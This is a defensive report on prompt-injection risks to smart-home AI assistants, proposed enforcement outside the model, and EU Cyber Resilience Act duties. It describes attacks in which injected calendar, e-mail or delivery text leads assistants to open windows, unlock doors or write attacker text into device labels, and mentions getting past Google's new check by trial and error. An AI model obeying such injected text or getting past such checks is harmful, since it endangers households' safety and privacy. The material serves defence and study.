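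Google is less cautious about locking doors than about unlocking them. Its *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* suggests asking the speaker to lock all the doors. This difference makes sense, though locking a door can shut someone out.

The restriction has also annoyed some owners. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a thread on Google's forum, ElPell complained that a watch couldn't open a garage door. A community specialist's suggestions included switching the watch back to the older Google Assistant, which still allowed such actions. If enough owners do this, the restriction will protect fewer homes than Google intends.

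Google's guide to Gemini for Home explains voice recognition and the command history but doesn't mention confirmations. The speakers may well ask for confirmation in some cases, but owners can't learn which ones from the guide.

### From 2.5 to 1.17

Nassi and colleagues also recalculated the likelihood of their attacks, assuming five defences that they had proposed themselves: isolating the agents from each other, checking inputs and outputs, comparing runs with and without outside data, requiring approval for actions that follow from outside data, and limiting chains of tool calls. The new score therefore does not assess Google's changes.

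| Factor | Before | After | What the attacker is assumed to need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 | A cluster of powerful AI chips |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 | Doctoral-level skills in AI |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 | Nothing, as any time will do |
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 | Details of how the defences work |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 | Several months |
| User interaction | 2 | 2 | A routine request from the victim |

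The average falls from 15/6 = 2.5 to 7/6 ≈ 1.17. The study's scale rates an average of at least 0.6 and below 1.2 as "unlikely", so the attacks are just below the cutoff for "moderately likely". If any one factor were a point higher, the average would be 8/6 ≈ 1.33, which is "moderately likely", and the risk of an opened window would be high instead of medium.

The researchers based these scores on estimates of how much effort an attacker would need, not on attacks against a defended assistant. They gave the same estimate for very different levels of protection. Opening a window and deleting a calendar event both score 1.17, although the first has all five defences against it and the second has only the limit on chains of tool calls. That limit requires approval for a second tool call in the same turn, but in the demonstration Gemini deleted the event a turn later, so the limit might not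 have applied.

SafeBreach's later attack is another reason to doubt the score, because Yair got past Google's new check by trial and error. If an attacker could get past the five defences in the calculation in the same way, the knowledge factor would be closer to 2 than 0, and the average would be 9/6 = 1.5. Yair's success doesn't refute the score, however, because Google's defences weren't those five.

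### What a confirmation has to show

A confirmation prompt helps only if it gives the user a reason to refuse. "Shall I continue?" doesn't, because the user will assume it refers to their own request. The prompt should name the device and the action, and mention that the assistant has just read an invitation from outside the household. The application can supply these details because it has the structured tool call and a record of the sources it fetched.

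The model shouldn't write the confirmation question, because an attacker who has manipulated the model may be able to change the question too. In SafeBreach's attack, the user said "yes" to something that sounded harmless. An approval should cover only a single execution of the command shown.

Software that asks a user for confirmation must check that the answer came from the user. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before starting certain tasks but didn't check that a person had clicked, so another browser extension could fake the click. The flaw was more serious if the user had let the assistant act without asking.

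Confirmation can be fairly clear on a screen. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* tells users to review each task and then confirm or decline it. But if every command needed approval, a household that gives twenty commands a day would face 7,300 requests a year, and someone who has approved thousands of genuine requests probably won't read the next one carefully. Asking only about the two riskiest commands a day would still mean 730 requests a year. A more cautious model can increase the number of requests. Zhang and colleagues found that one such model asked about nearly every clip.

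Neither Google's response nor the calendar study reports how many users would refuse a malicious request. Few users in the 2016 SmartThings survey recognised what a battery monitor app could steal, but the survey tested whether they understood the risk, not whether they would pay attention to a confirmation request.

### Voice, absence and emergencies

A spoken confirmation question has to be short, so it is likely to leave out the sender and the reason. The microphone may also pick up an answer from someone else. Google's Continued Conversation setting keeps its speakers listening for a few seconds after a reply without another "Hey Google", so a "yes" from the television might count as confirmation unless the speaker checks the voice. Sending the question to the owner's phone would solve this, but a guest who wants the heating on would have to wait for the owner to answer.

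The assistant needs a default for when nobody answers a confirmation request. Refusing is safer when the request is to unlock the front door, but if a pipe has burst, shutting off the water is safer than waiting. An owner who is away can answer from her phone, but she can't see whether the person asking to be let in is the plumber. A request at three in the morning may wake her, and she may approve it just to stop the notifications.

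Asking the user for confirmation during a fire delays any action. Owners shouldn't depend on the assistant to respond to a fire, as Google warns. Alarms and shut-off valves can instead follow fixed rules that don't involve a language model.

### Countdown or undo

Nassi and colleagues suggest two other ways to involve the user. With a countdown, the assistant announces an action and carries it out unless someone cancels in time. With an undo button, it acts first and lets the user reverse the action.

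A countdown is less tiring than a confirmation because the user can ignore it when the command is right. But ignoring it also lets a malicious command through, so it offers no protection when everyone is asleep or out. The researchers recommend it only as a last resort and leave it out of their revised score, because it puts the burden on the user. This is a little inconsistent, since several of the defences they count also end by asking the user.

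Undoing a command works well for devices whose effects end when the device stops. For other devices, the reverse command restores the setting but doesn't undo what happened in the meantime.

| Action | Reverse command | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on a light | Switch it off | Almost nothing |
| Switching on a boiler | Switch it off | The fuel used |
| Opening a window | Close it | A photograph taken through it, or a burglar already inside |
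| Unlocking a door | Lock it | Anyone who has come in |
| Streaming a camera | Stop the stream | Pictures a stranger has saved |
| Opening a water valve | Close it | Water already on the floor |

The study rates the operational damage from an opened window as minor, because the user can easily close it, but it rates the damage to privacy as critical. An undo button addresses only the operational damage.

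An undo button is probably enough for lights and curtains, and it saves people from having to confirm routine commands every evening. Doors, cameras and water valves need someone to approve a command before the device acts, unless the command is to shut off a leak or let people escape a fire. The notice that accompanies an undo button is still useful for these devices, because an owner who learns immediately that the back door is open can phone a neighbour.

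## Limits enforced outside the model

Ordinary code must decide when to ask for approval, because an attacker who misled the model could also get it to skip that step. The code sits between the model and the devices, reads each structured tool call and passes on only those its rules permit. An e-mail may cause the model to send a command to unlock the back door, but its wording has no effect on a program that refuses every unlock command after 10 pm. An attacker who misleads the model can still do harm, but only through calls the rules allow.

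*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls safety instructions in a prompt "Pretty Please" policies, which can guide a model but don't enforce anything. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) keeps the policy out of the model's context and has the policy checker fail closed, so an error in the checker blocks every action. Failing closed is sensible for a door lock, but a crashed checker could leave a house without heating in winter, so the boiler needs a thermostat that works without the agent.

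Such code should follow two principles, least privilege and complete mediation. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, trace both to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Least privilege means that a program has only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Complete mediation means that every command is checked, even if all the program's earlier commands passed. A hub breaks this rule if it checks a token when an assistant connects and then accepts every later command without checking it. A home also breaks it if an agent can bypass the check by using a device maker's app.

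Home Assistant's Assist interface applies least privilege by limiting a model to exposed devices. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez note that it also limits the model to intents, which are predefined kinds of request. A general-purpose agent is harder to restrict because its permissions have to change with the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can perform many functions, so nobody can list in advance the permissions it needs, whereas they could for a program that only reads a thermostat.

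### What the code can check

Each mechanism in the table stops some commands and lets others through.

| Mechanism | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Commands the token doesn't cover, or that arrive after it expires | Any command the token covers, whoever caused it |
| Typed commands with value ranges | 400 per cent brightness, or text in place of a number | A harmful value within the range |
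| Policies by device and time | Unlocking the door at night | Unlocking it for a burglar at noon |
| Tracking data from outsiders | A boiler command that depends on a stranger's e-mail | A harmful command based on the owner's own mistake |
| Signed tool definitions | A description that an intruder has altered | A malicious description that the publisher signed |
| Signed messages with replay protection | Forged, altered or repeated messages | New messages from an intruder who has the key |
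| Topic permissions on the broker | A lock command from a program that may only control lamps | A harmful command on a permitted topic |

The publisher signs a tool definition by using a private key to compute a signature from the tool's exact name, description and parameters. The application checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one word. This protects owners if an intruder takes over the tool server without getting the private key, but not if the publisher sells the business along with the key. The application should also store a fingerprint of the definition the owner approved and ask for approval again if the definition changes. Neither check shows that the original text was harmless.

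Messages between agents can use a simpler kind of signature. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses it to compute a short code from the message, and the receiver recomputes the code and checks that the two match. An unlock message that is copied and resent would still have a valid code, so the signed part also needs a counter or timestamp, and the receiver has to reject any message that is old or already used.

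In the home where a broker accepted forged messages from an intruder with a login, signatures would have exposed the messages with a missing or false sender, provided each agent had its own key. With a shared key, any agent could still sign as another. Replay protection would have stopped the copied message. Topic permissions would have stopped the direct command to a safety-critical topic by letting only the checking program publish there. Without that restriction, the agents could bypass every other rule.

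### The Device Context Protocol

Small devices have little memory for checks like these, so *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, May 2026) proposes putting most of the checks in a "bridge", a program that runs on a larger computer and sits between the model and the devices. Each device has a manifest, a text file listing the commands it accepts. A lamp's manifest might specify that brightness is a percentage between 0 and 100, and that changing it requires a permission called "lamp.write".

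When the model calls a tool, the bridge first verifies the session's token, which is signed, expires after a set time and lists the permissions granted. It then rejects unknown commands and parameters, and checks that each value has the right type and is in range. It sends the command to the device only after these checks pass. The manifest also gives the model each value's unit, because a model asked to "raise the temperature to 72" might send 72 to a heater that works in Celsius. If the model still made this mistake, the bridge would reject the value if the heater's range ended at 30.

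The message starts with a six-byte header, which contains the protocol version (one byte), the kind of message, such as a call, a reply or an error (one byte), a sequence number (two bytes) and a code identifying the command (two bytes). The code is calculated from the command's name, so the bridge and the device don't have to exchange a list of codes. The parameters follow in CBOR, a compact binary alternative to JSON, and a 16-byte signature is optional. Setting a lamp to 50 per cent takes 19 bytes, or 35 with the signature, compared with about 180 for the equivalent MCP message.

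The two-byte sequence number could support replay protection, but Yang doesn't describe a check that makes a device reject old numbers. Two bytes also allow only 65,536 values, so a device that received 1,000 messages a day would use them all in about 66 days. It would then need a new key or have to accept old numbers again.

The protocol also supports dry runs, in which a device reports what a command would do without carrying it out. The bridge encourages but doesn't require a dry run before irreversible actions such as unlocking a door, so a misled model could skip it.

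Yang ran the software on two boards with ESP32 chips, which are cheap and common in home-made devices, and both passed all 13 test exchanges. The code also compiled for five other chips, but Yang hadn't yet run it on them. It added 27.6 kilobytes of program storage, well above the original target of 16, and 0.6 kilobytes of working memory. Yang compares the 0.6 with 74 kilobytes for IoT-MCP, an earlier version of MCP for small devices, but the 0.6 covers only the protocol's fixed memory, while the 74 is a peak. The complete lamp program needed 22.7 kilobytes. The smallest chips Yang hopes to support have 32 kilobytes of storage, and the protocol alone would fill 86 per cent of that.

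The checks added almost no delay. A command and its reply took a median of 15.60 milliseconds, compared with 15.59 for a version without checks on the same board. The serial cable and the computer's scheduling accounted for nearly all of the round-trip time. The checks listed for the test don't include the signature, and Yang didn't time the protocol over MQTT or radio.

### 675 calls to a lamp

Yang also tested the bridge's checks against real model output. Five models could set a lamp's brightness, change its label or reboot it. They received 60 adversarial prompts, three times each, and produced 675 usable calls, which Yang passed through the checks.

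In one of the six categories, the prompts led the models to make 138 reboot calls. The bridge rejected them all because the token didn't include permission to reboot. The same check would have accepted them if the owner had granted that permission.

The prompt injections led to 160 calls, and the bridge rejected 125, or 78 per cent. A caption in the paper gives 50 per cent, apparently from an earlier, smaller run. Seven of the 160 were reboot calls, and the token check stopped them all. In the other 153, the model had copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label, and limits on length and characters stopped 118. The bridge accepted the remaining 35. Hubs such as Home Assistant put device names in the prompt, so an accepted label could bring the attacker's text into later conversations.

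Value-range checks were needed less often. When a prompt asked for a brightness of 200, the models usually lowered it to 100 themselves, and the bridge rejected only 11 per cent of the calls in that category.

MCP's checks rejected 1 per cent of the injection calls and none of the reboots, partly because of how Yang set up the comparison. MCP describes parameters in JSON Schema, which can also express ranges and text patterns. An ordinary web interface with well-written rules and permission scopes matched the new protocol's results, so the test mainly shows that writing the rules down helps. Yang added the text limits only after a first run in which the bridge accepted every label, and didn't test how many legitimate commands the rules would block.

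### Rules that depend on the situation

The bridge applies the same checks at noon and at midnight. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, describe a policy runtime, a program that runs an agent and decides whether to allow each proposed call, deny it or ask a person. It isn't designed for homes, but its rules could suit one. Each rule has the form

*r* = (*q*ₙ, *q*ₐ, *q*ₛ, *o*),

where the three *q*s are conditions on the tool's name, its arguments and the current state, and *o* is the outcome. If all three conditions hold, the rule applies. A household could write a rule with the turn-off tool, the front-door lock, any time after 10 pm and "deny".

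Agentao checks each tool call against its permanent bans, read-only mode, bans for the current run, the owner's rules, and the preset rules for the chosen mode, in that order. It applies the first match. If nothing matches, Agentao asks a person for confirmation only if the tool is marked as requiring it, and otherwise allows the call. Jin and colleagues call this procedure conservative, but if a developer forgot to mark a new shutter tool, it could run unchecked. A home would be safer if Agentao denied these unmatched, unmarked calls.

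One of their examples also shows how a fixed rule can still depend on the model. An agent that answers customers may send a reply without review if its confidence is at least 0.9, but the model supplies the confidence value as an argument. An attacker who can make the model write a bad reply can probably also make it report a confidence of 0.95. A rule for a lock should use only facts that the model can't set, such as the time on the hub's clock.

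Agentao records the decision on every call and, if the call runs, its start and end. An owner whose boiler had run all night could see which call started it and whether anyone had approved it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not evaluated the runtime quantitatively, so it is unknown how much it delays tasks or how often it makes them fail. Rules of this kind may require little extra computation, since *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) found that handwritten policies add almost nothing to the text a model has to process.

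### Planning before reading the mail

CaMeL, a design from 2025, keeps untrusted content away from the model that chooses the actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a privileged model that plans the task and a quarantined model that handles the untrusted content. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may see it.

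Suppose the owner asks what is in her calendar. The planner writes a program that fetches the events, has the quarantined model summarise them and shows her the summary. If an event's title contains an instruction to open the window, the quarantined model may treat it as a command, but it has no tools, and the program has no step that opens a window.

The attacker may still be able to change a value. If the owner asks for the heating to come on an hour before her first appointment, the program has to take the time from her calendar. If the policy accepts times from strangers, a stranger's invitation for 5 am could start the boiler at 4 am, which would waste fuel but wouldn't open the door.

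*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on the values passed to tools. A separate model, which doesn't see outside text, works out from the request which tools the task needs and where each argument may come from. Fixed code then checks every call. If the owner asks the assistant to let the plumber in at the time given in his e-mail, a call that uses a different time taken from the group chat should fail the check, even though the tool and the door are the same. When a task needs an unforeseen step, another model can review it and add a permission. This makes the system more flexible, but it also allows a model's judgement to widen the rules.

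### What the designs cost

Researchers usually use AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, to measure how much these designs hinder an agent's work. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) cites results for CaMeL and for Progent, which checks each call against rules about tools and arguments. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies, each added to AgentDojo's built-in defence. One, from a system called FIDES, forbids any consequential call once untrusted content has entered the conversation. The other depends on where the data in a call came from.

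| Design | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Other measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 84% | 77% | 12.95 times the delay |
| ToolFence | | 2 points fewer | 1.63 times the delay |
| Progent | 79.4% | 76.3% | |
| AgentSandbox | 83.8% | 82.0% | |
| FIDES policy | 83.7% | 33.2% | |
| Data-origin policy | 83.7% | 62.5% | |
| Device Context Protocol | Not tested | Not tested | 27.6 KB of storage, 0.6 KB of memory |
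| Agentao | Not tested | Not tested | Not measured |

The tests used different models, so small differences between rows mean little. Zhang, Su and colleagues built AgentSandbox around least privilege, complete mediation, layered defences and ease of use. It gives each task a temporary agent with only the data it needs, and the average attack success rate fell from about 44 to 4 per cent.

CaMeL's real loss is probably larger than seven points. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks when it was rerun with the policy checks switched on. On AgentDyn, a benchmark that requires agents to adapt their plans as they go, CaMeL reportedly completed none. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) attributes this to tasks that continue beyond the first request. A home repair is often like this, since the next step depends on what the error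 log contains. A plan written in advance has to cover every possibility. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the average plan grew from about five tool calls on AgentDojo to 41 when the agent had to operate a whole computer.

Stopping the last few attacks can mean that an agent completes fewer tasks. In *SPA* (2026), four of 949 attacks succeeded against an agent that planned first but didn't track data. Tracking stopped those four, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53 to 29 per cent. That might be a good trade for an agent that controls a front door, but it would be a poor one for lamps.

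The delay would also bother a household. Li and colleagues timed CaMeL at 81.7 seconds per run, compared with 6.31 without a defence. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured 165 seconds with one model and 105 with another. That is too long to wait for a lamp, although a single command should take less time than an office task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL also needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text for a typical task. *Kairos* (2026), whose fixed policy consults a model only in unclear cases, added 17.7 per cent overhead when there was no attack.

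*Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends reusing plans known to be safe and extracting simple values with ordinary code. In internal tests, the two together cut delay and the amount of text processed by up to half. Both ideas suit a home, where people give the same few commands every day. A command that needs no outside text can skip the second model.

### Twelve paths instead of 24

The hypothetical household with four sources written by outsiders and six device tools had 24 paths from a source to a tool. Suppose its owner now lets outsiders' text trigger only the lights, the shutters and the vacuum cleaner without confirmation, because their commands are easy to reverse. This leaves 4 × 3 = 12 paths that need no confirmation, and none of them reaches the lock, the boiler or the cameras.

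The code that enforces this can be simple. When the assistant reads an invitation, an e-mail, a web page or a group chat, the application marks the conversation and from then on asks the owner before passing on any command for the other three tools. The mark has to stay until a new conversation starts, because the attack on Gemini took effect only after the user's next message. Any note the assistant saves during the conversation needs the same mark, or a stranger's instruction could return a week later in an unmarked conversation.

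The rule also inconveniences the owner, because it treats her own calendar entries like a stranger's invitations, since both arrive through the calendar. When she was due back from a holiday at six, the assistant used to read the entry and switch on the boiler at five. Now the application asks her first, but she is on a plane and can't answer, so she comes home to a cold house.

She could make an exception with a small program, written in ordinary code, that reads the start times of calendar entries she created herself and switches on the boiler an hour earlier, to at most 20 °C and for at most two hours. No model would read the titles, and an attacker would need access to her account. But somebody has to write the program, and it covers only this one case. An exception for everything in the calendar would take a minute to set up but would reopen one of the 12 closed paths.

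Tracking data can at least reduce how often an agent asks the user for approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the agents that track data ask only about calls that fail a policy check. In this household, a spoken request for heat in a new conversation would need no approval.

### When a permitted command does harm

Each of the three unrestricted tools can still do harm if used at the wrong moment. The lights could go out while someone is on the stairs, or the shutters could open while someone is undressing, even if the token, value, signature and topic are all valid. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes a similar limit for data, where fixed rules without context can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved recipient but not from sharing too much with an approved one.

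A policy that restricts actions by device and time helps in situations its author anticipated. The owner could forbid the assistant to open the bedroom shutters before eight, or to switch off the stair light while the motion sensor detects someone. She could also limit how often a device may change state, so that an attacker couldn't flash the lights all night. The Device Context Protocol's tokens can't express a limit like this, because they list permissions without restricting their rate or values.

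### When the hub is compromised

An intruder who controls the computer that runs the checks can switch them off. In Yang's design, devices assume that the bridge has approved every message they receive. Signatures don't help against a compromised bridge, because it holds the key and can put a valid signature on an unlock command. Yang accepts this weakness so that the protocol can run on cheap chips. Matter, a smart-home standard, puts more of the security in the devices.

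Other designs rely on similar assumptions. Jin and colleagues don't try to protect against a fully compromised host. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway where language models propose defences against network attacks and fixed code decides which to activate. The gateway's guarantees don't cover compromised hardware or tampering with the fixed code.

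Some protection has to be in the device, where the hub can't change it. A boiler can have its own temperature cut-out, and a lock can require a code at the door for remote unlocking. Running the broker on a separate machine would also help a little, because its topic permissions would still apply to an intruder who had taken over an agent's computer. Those permissions wouldn't stop an intruder who had taken over the program allowed to command the lock.

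### When the rules are wrong

Fixed code enforces a rule as written, even if the rule contains a mistake. For example, an owner who wants to forbid unlocking at night might write a rule that applies when the hour is at least 22 and at most 6. No hour meets both conditions, so the rule never applies, and she may not notice until someone opens the door at night. Another owner might ban a tool called "unlock" without knowing that Home Assistant's turn-off tool can also unlock doors.

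*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that the strong guarantees of such systems hold only if the policy is correct. Owners are badly placed to write a correct policy. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ordinary users' rules usually end up as plain-language instructions that only the model enforces, while the most reliable systems require specialised languages or administrator rights.

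A model could translate the owner's wishes into formal rules, as in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, where a separate program checks that the model hasn't invented anything the rules refer to. Such a check could confirm that the front door named in a rule exists, but not that 10 pm is the time the owner meant. The hub could show her what a new rule would have blocked last week. If the list is empty, or includes times she took out the bins, she can correct the rule before relying on it.

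### When another device completes the action

The 12 open paths end at the lights, the shutters and the vacuum cleaner, but they may indirectly affect other devices. If this household had a rule like the one that unlocked a patio door when a robot vacuum set off the motion sensor, a stranger's e-mail could unlock the door by starting the vacuum cleaner, which needs no confirmation, even though no path leads to the lock.

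None of the seven mechanisms would normally stop this. The agent's token covers the vacuum cleaner, the command is valid, and the hub unlocks the door under its own authority. Data tracking could mark the command to start the vacuum cleaner as coming from an outsider, but the motion sensor only reports movement, so the mark is lost.

The household could apply its policy for the lock to the hub's automations as well as to the agent's calls. The hub would then block any automation from unlocking a door, whatever triggered it, unless a resident confirmed the unlock or a smoke alarm was sounding. People who like the door to unlock automatically when they arrive home would have to confirm it on their phones.

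## Legal duties when a fault spans several companies

An owner without such a rule for her lock might learn from a break-in that she needed one. She would then want someone to find the cause, fix it and warn other households, but might have to ask four companies.

Suppose she has installed a parcel plugin so that couriers can leave deliveries in her hall. When a delivery notice arrives, the plugin passes its text to her assistant, which unlocks the door through the lock maker's official interface. A burglar sends a fake notice, and the door opens. The plugin's author can show that the plugin passed on the notice accurately. The assistant's provider can show that the model used a tool the owner had approved, for the purpose she had approved. The hub's developer can show that the hub forwarded a well-formed command, and the lock maker can show that its server received a genuine token with permission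 to unlock. All of these components worked as documented, but none of them checked whether a courier had sent the notice.

DJI's missing access check was a simpler case, because one company made the robots and ran the server.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The manufacturer has to assess the risks of the product's intended and reasonably foreseeable use. Where those risks make it relevant, the product must:

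- "limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces"
- keep out people and programs without authorisation
- protect commands against manipulation that the user hasn't authorised
- record relevant internal activity, unless the user opts out.

A lock maker's official interface is an external interface, so the maker has to consider what other companies' programs could do with it. The maker would struggle to argue that an assistant's use of the interface was unforeseeable, because it published the interface. It could offer separate permissions for locking and unlocking, or require a code for remote unlocking. The Act requires only security appropriate to the risk, so it doesn't prescribe either measure.

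Manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities without delay, provide security updates, normally for free, and provide a contact for reporting flaws. These duties last for as long as people can expect to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. A lock that should last fifteen years therefore needs more than five years of support.

If a manufacturer learns that an attacker has exploited a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must send these reports to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also tell affected users. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover,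 whichever is higher.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most other duties will apply from 11 December 2027. These dates haven't changed, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide last updated in September. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2025) concerned obvious errors in the text. The title of the April 2026 draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, doesn't list the Act among the laws to be amended (Council of the EU, *Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026).

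Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a lock that reaches the EU market before December 2027 is subject only to the reporting duties, unless the maker later modifies it substantially. If someone exploits a flaw in a lock bought today, the maker has to report it and warn users, but the Act doesn't require a fix. Adding an interface for agents to an old lock in 2028 could count as a substantial modification if it increased the risk in a way the maker hadn't foreseen. Even then, the maker wouldn't have to make the whole lock comply with the Act, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission published on 27 July. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects the national authorities that police the market to consult it.

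### The maker's cloud, the assistant and the free connector

The lock maker's own cloud service counts as part of the lock. The Act covers "remote data processing" if the manufacturer designed the software, or had it designed, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. One example in the Act is a cloud function that lets people control smart home devices remotely. The security company SCHUTZWERK writes in *The new CRA guidance in practice* that a maker's own software can count even when it runs on another company's infrastructure, whereas a generic storage service normally doesn't.

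An independent assistant isn't part of the lock, because another company designed it, but it can be a product itself. The Act lists both "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" and smart door locks as important products, which need a stricter assessment. However, Orrick explains that the Act covers software only if users receive it and can operate it on their side, so software that people only use remotely is usually outside the Act.

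A smart speaker or a phone app would therefore be covered, and probably also the provider's own model service if the app can't work without it. The same assistant on a website might not be covered, which is odd because it can open the same door. If a speaker's maker rents its model from another company, the model service probably doesn't count as part of the speaker.

The Act's rules for manufacturers usually don't apply to a free open-source connector. Orrick reports that software counts as placed on the market if someone charges for it, uses it to make money from other products or services, or demands personal data for purposes such as advertising. A person who publishes a free connector as a hobby has no duties under the Act. An organisation that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use may be an "open-source software steward". Stewards must have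 a security policy, cooperate with authorities and meet limited reporting duties, but authorities can't fine them.

Legal duties also depend on who installs the connector. A company that sells a hub with a free connector already on it must check the connector, fix any vulnerabilities it finds and tell the developers about them. If the owner installs the same connector herself, the hub's seller hasn't integrated it, so probably nobody has a duty to fix it. She would depend on the developers' goodwill, as users of ha-mcp did when it had two flaws.

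The parcel plugin's author would be a manufacturer under the Act if the plugin ran on the owner's computer and cost money, even if the author worked alone. A free plugin, or one that ran only on the author's server, would probably be outside the Act. The store that listed the plugin might have some duties as a distributor, but only if it supplied plugins commercially. Hosting software isn't enough to make a store a distributor under the Act.

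### Who investigates, patches and warns

After the burglary, each company would have different information and different ways to prevent another one.

| Company | What its records could show | What it could switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Lock maker | A valid unlock command and the token used | Every command that uses the assistant's access |
| Hub developer | Little, unless the owner shares the hub's logs | Nothing until owners install an update |
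| Assistant provider | The notice, the prompt and the tool call | The plugin, for all its customers |
| Plugin author | The notice | The plugin, if it depends on the author's server |

The Act makes each manufacturer responsible for its own product and doesn't appoint anyone to investigate the combination. If the owner complained to the lock maker, the company would have to follow its procedure for handling reported vulnerabilities, but it might find a valid token and close the case. Only the assistant's records would connect the notice to the unlock command. The Act's logging requirement applies to each product separately and doesn't include a shared identifier that would help the companies match their records.

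This could also delay the reports. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission's guidance says the 24-hour reporting period starts once an initial assessment gives the manufacturer reasonable certainty. If every company stopped after finding that its own part had worked, that period might never start. The owner could instead report an actively exploited vulnerability to the national response team, which would have to inform the manufacturer, but someone would first have to work out which manufacturer to inform.

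The assistant provider is probably best placed to stop further burglaries, because it could disable just that plugin. The lock maker sees only the assistant's token, so blocking that token would also cut off customers who had never installed the plugin. For a lasting fix, the plugin could check each notice with the courier company, the assistant could ask the owner before unlocking, or the lock could require a code. Any one of these would have stopped the burglar, so each company could argue that another should make the change. The code would also work against other plugins.

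The assistant provider would also know which customers had the plugin, so it could warn them directly, while the lock maker could only warn everyone who had connected an assistant. However, the manufacturer of the vulnerable product has the duty to warn users, so which company had to do so would depend on which product the companies or authorities considered vulnerable. If that manufacturer didn't warn users in time, the national team could.

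One provision of the Act seems to suit a case like this. If a product meets all the requirements but still presents a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers people's safety, the national market authority must order measures to deal with it. The authority could make the lock maker change its interface even though the lock had passed its assessment. But it would have to examine the lock, the assistant or the plugin as a product, since the provision doesn't cover combinations as such.

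None of this would compensate the owner for what the burglar took. A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if they weren't at fault. The owner would presumably still have to show which product was defective.

### Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. An assistant's tendency to obey text written by strangers appears to fit this definition. From December 2027, products must be sold without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Indirect prompt injection is a known weakness that no developer can fully prevent, so on a strict reading, no company could sell a home assistant that uses a language model to read messages from strangers. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this, because they listed home assistants among the products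 to be assessed and sold.

A more workable reading starts from the manufacturer's risk assessment. Orrick reports that the guidance accepts that manufacturers can't remove all risk, but that they may have to change a product's design, functions or intended purpose if the available measures don't reduce a risk enough. On this reading, an assistant could remain susceptible to injected text as long as, for example, a delivery notice alone couldn't make it unlock a door. This would favour limits enforced outside the model, because a manufacturer can show an assessor what they block. This reading is only an inference, because Orrick's summary mentions neither agents nor prompt injection, though it says the Commission may publish guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act.

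The reporting duty is narrower because it requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. Researchers' attacks on their own accounts, as in the calendar study, don't meet that test. Azdoufal's access to other people's vacuum cleaners probably wouldn't either, since he had no malicious purpose. DJI might still have had to report it as a severe incident. The new duty may therefore produce few reports about home agents, even if many are vulnerable. Researchers and companies can still report vulnerabilities voluntarily.

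### Objections from makers and open-source developers

Manufacturers wanted to know which cloud services they would be responsible for under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), from a body that represents technology companies, argued that the Act should not cover general-purpose cloud services unless their provider developed them specifically for the product. SCHUTZWERK interprets the Commission's guidance as largely consistent with this position.

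The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* says that a cloud service may still have overlapping duties under the Act and NIS2, an EU law on the security of networks and services. The overlap may mean duplicate work for a lock maker, but households face a bigger problem when no law covers a service.

The concern about open-source software was that rules for companies would also apply to people who give their work away. DIGITALEUROPE's *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) asked for examples of activities that shouldn't count as commercial, and the guidance now includes some. According to Orrick, developers can include a donation link or sell support separately without placing the software on the market.

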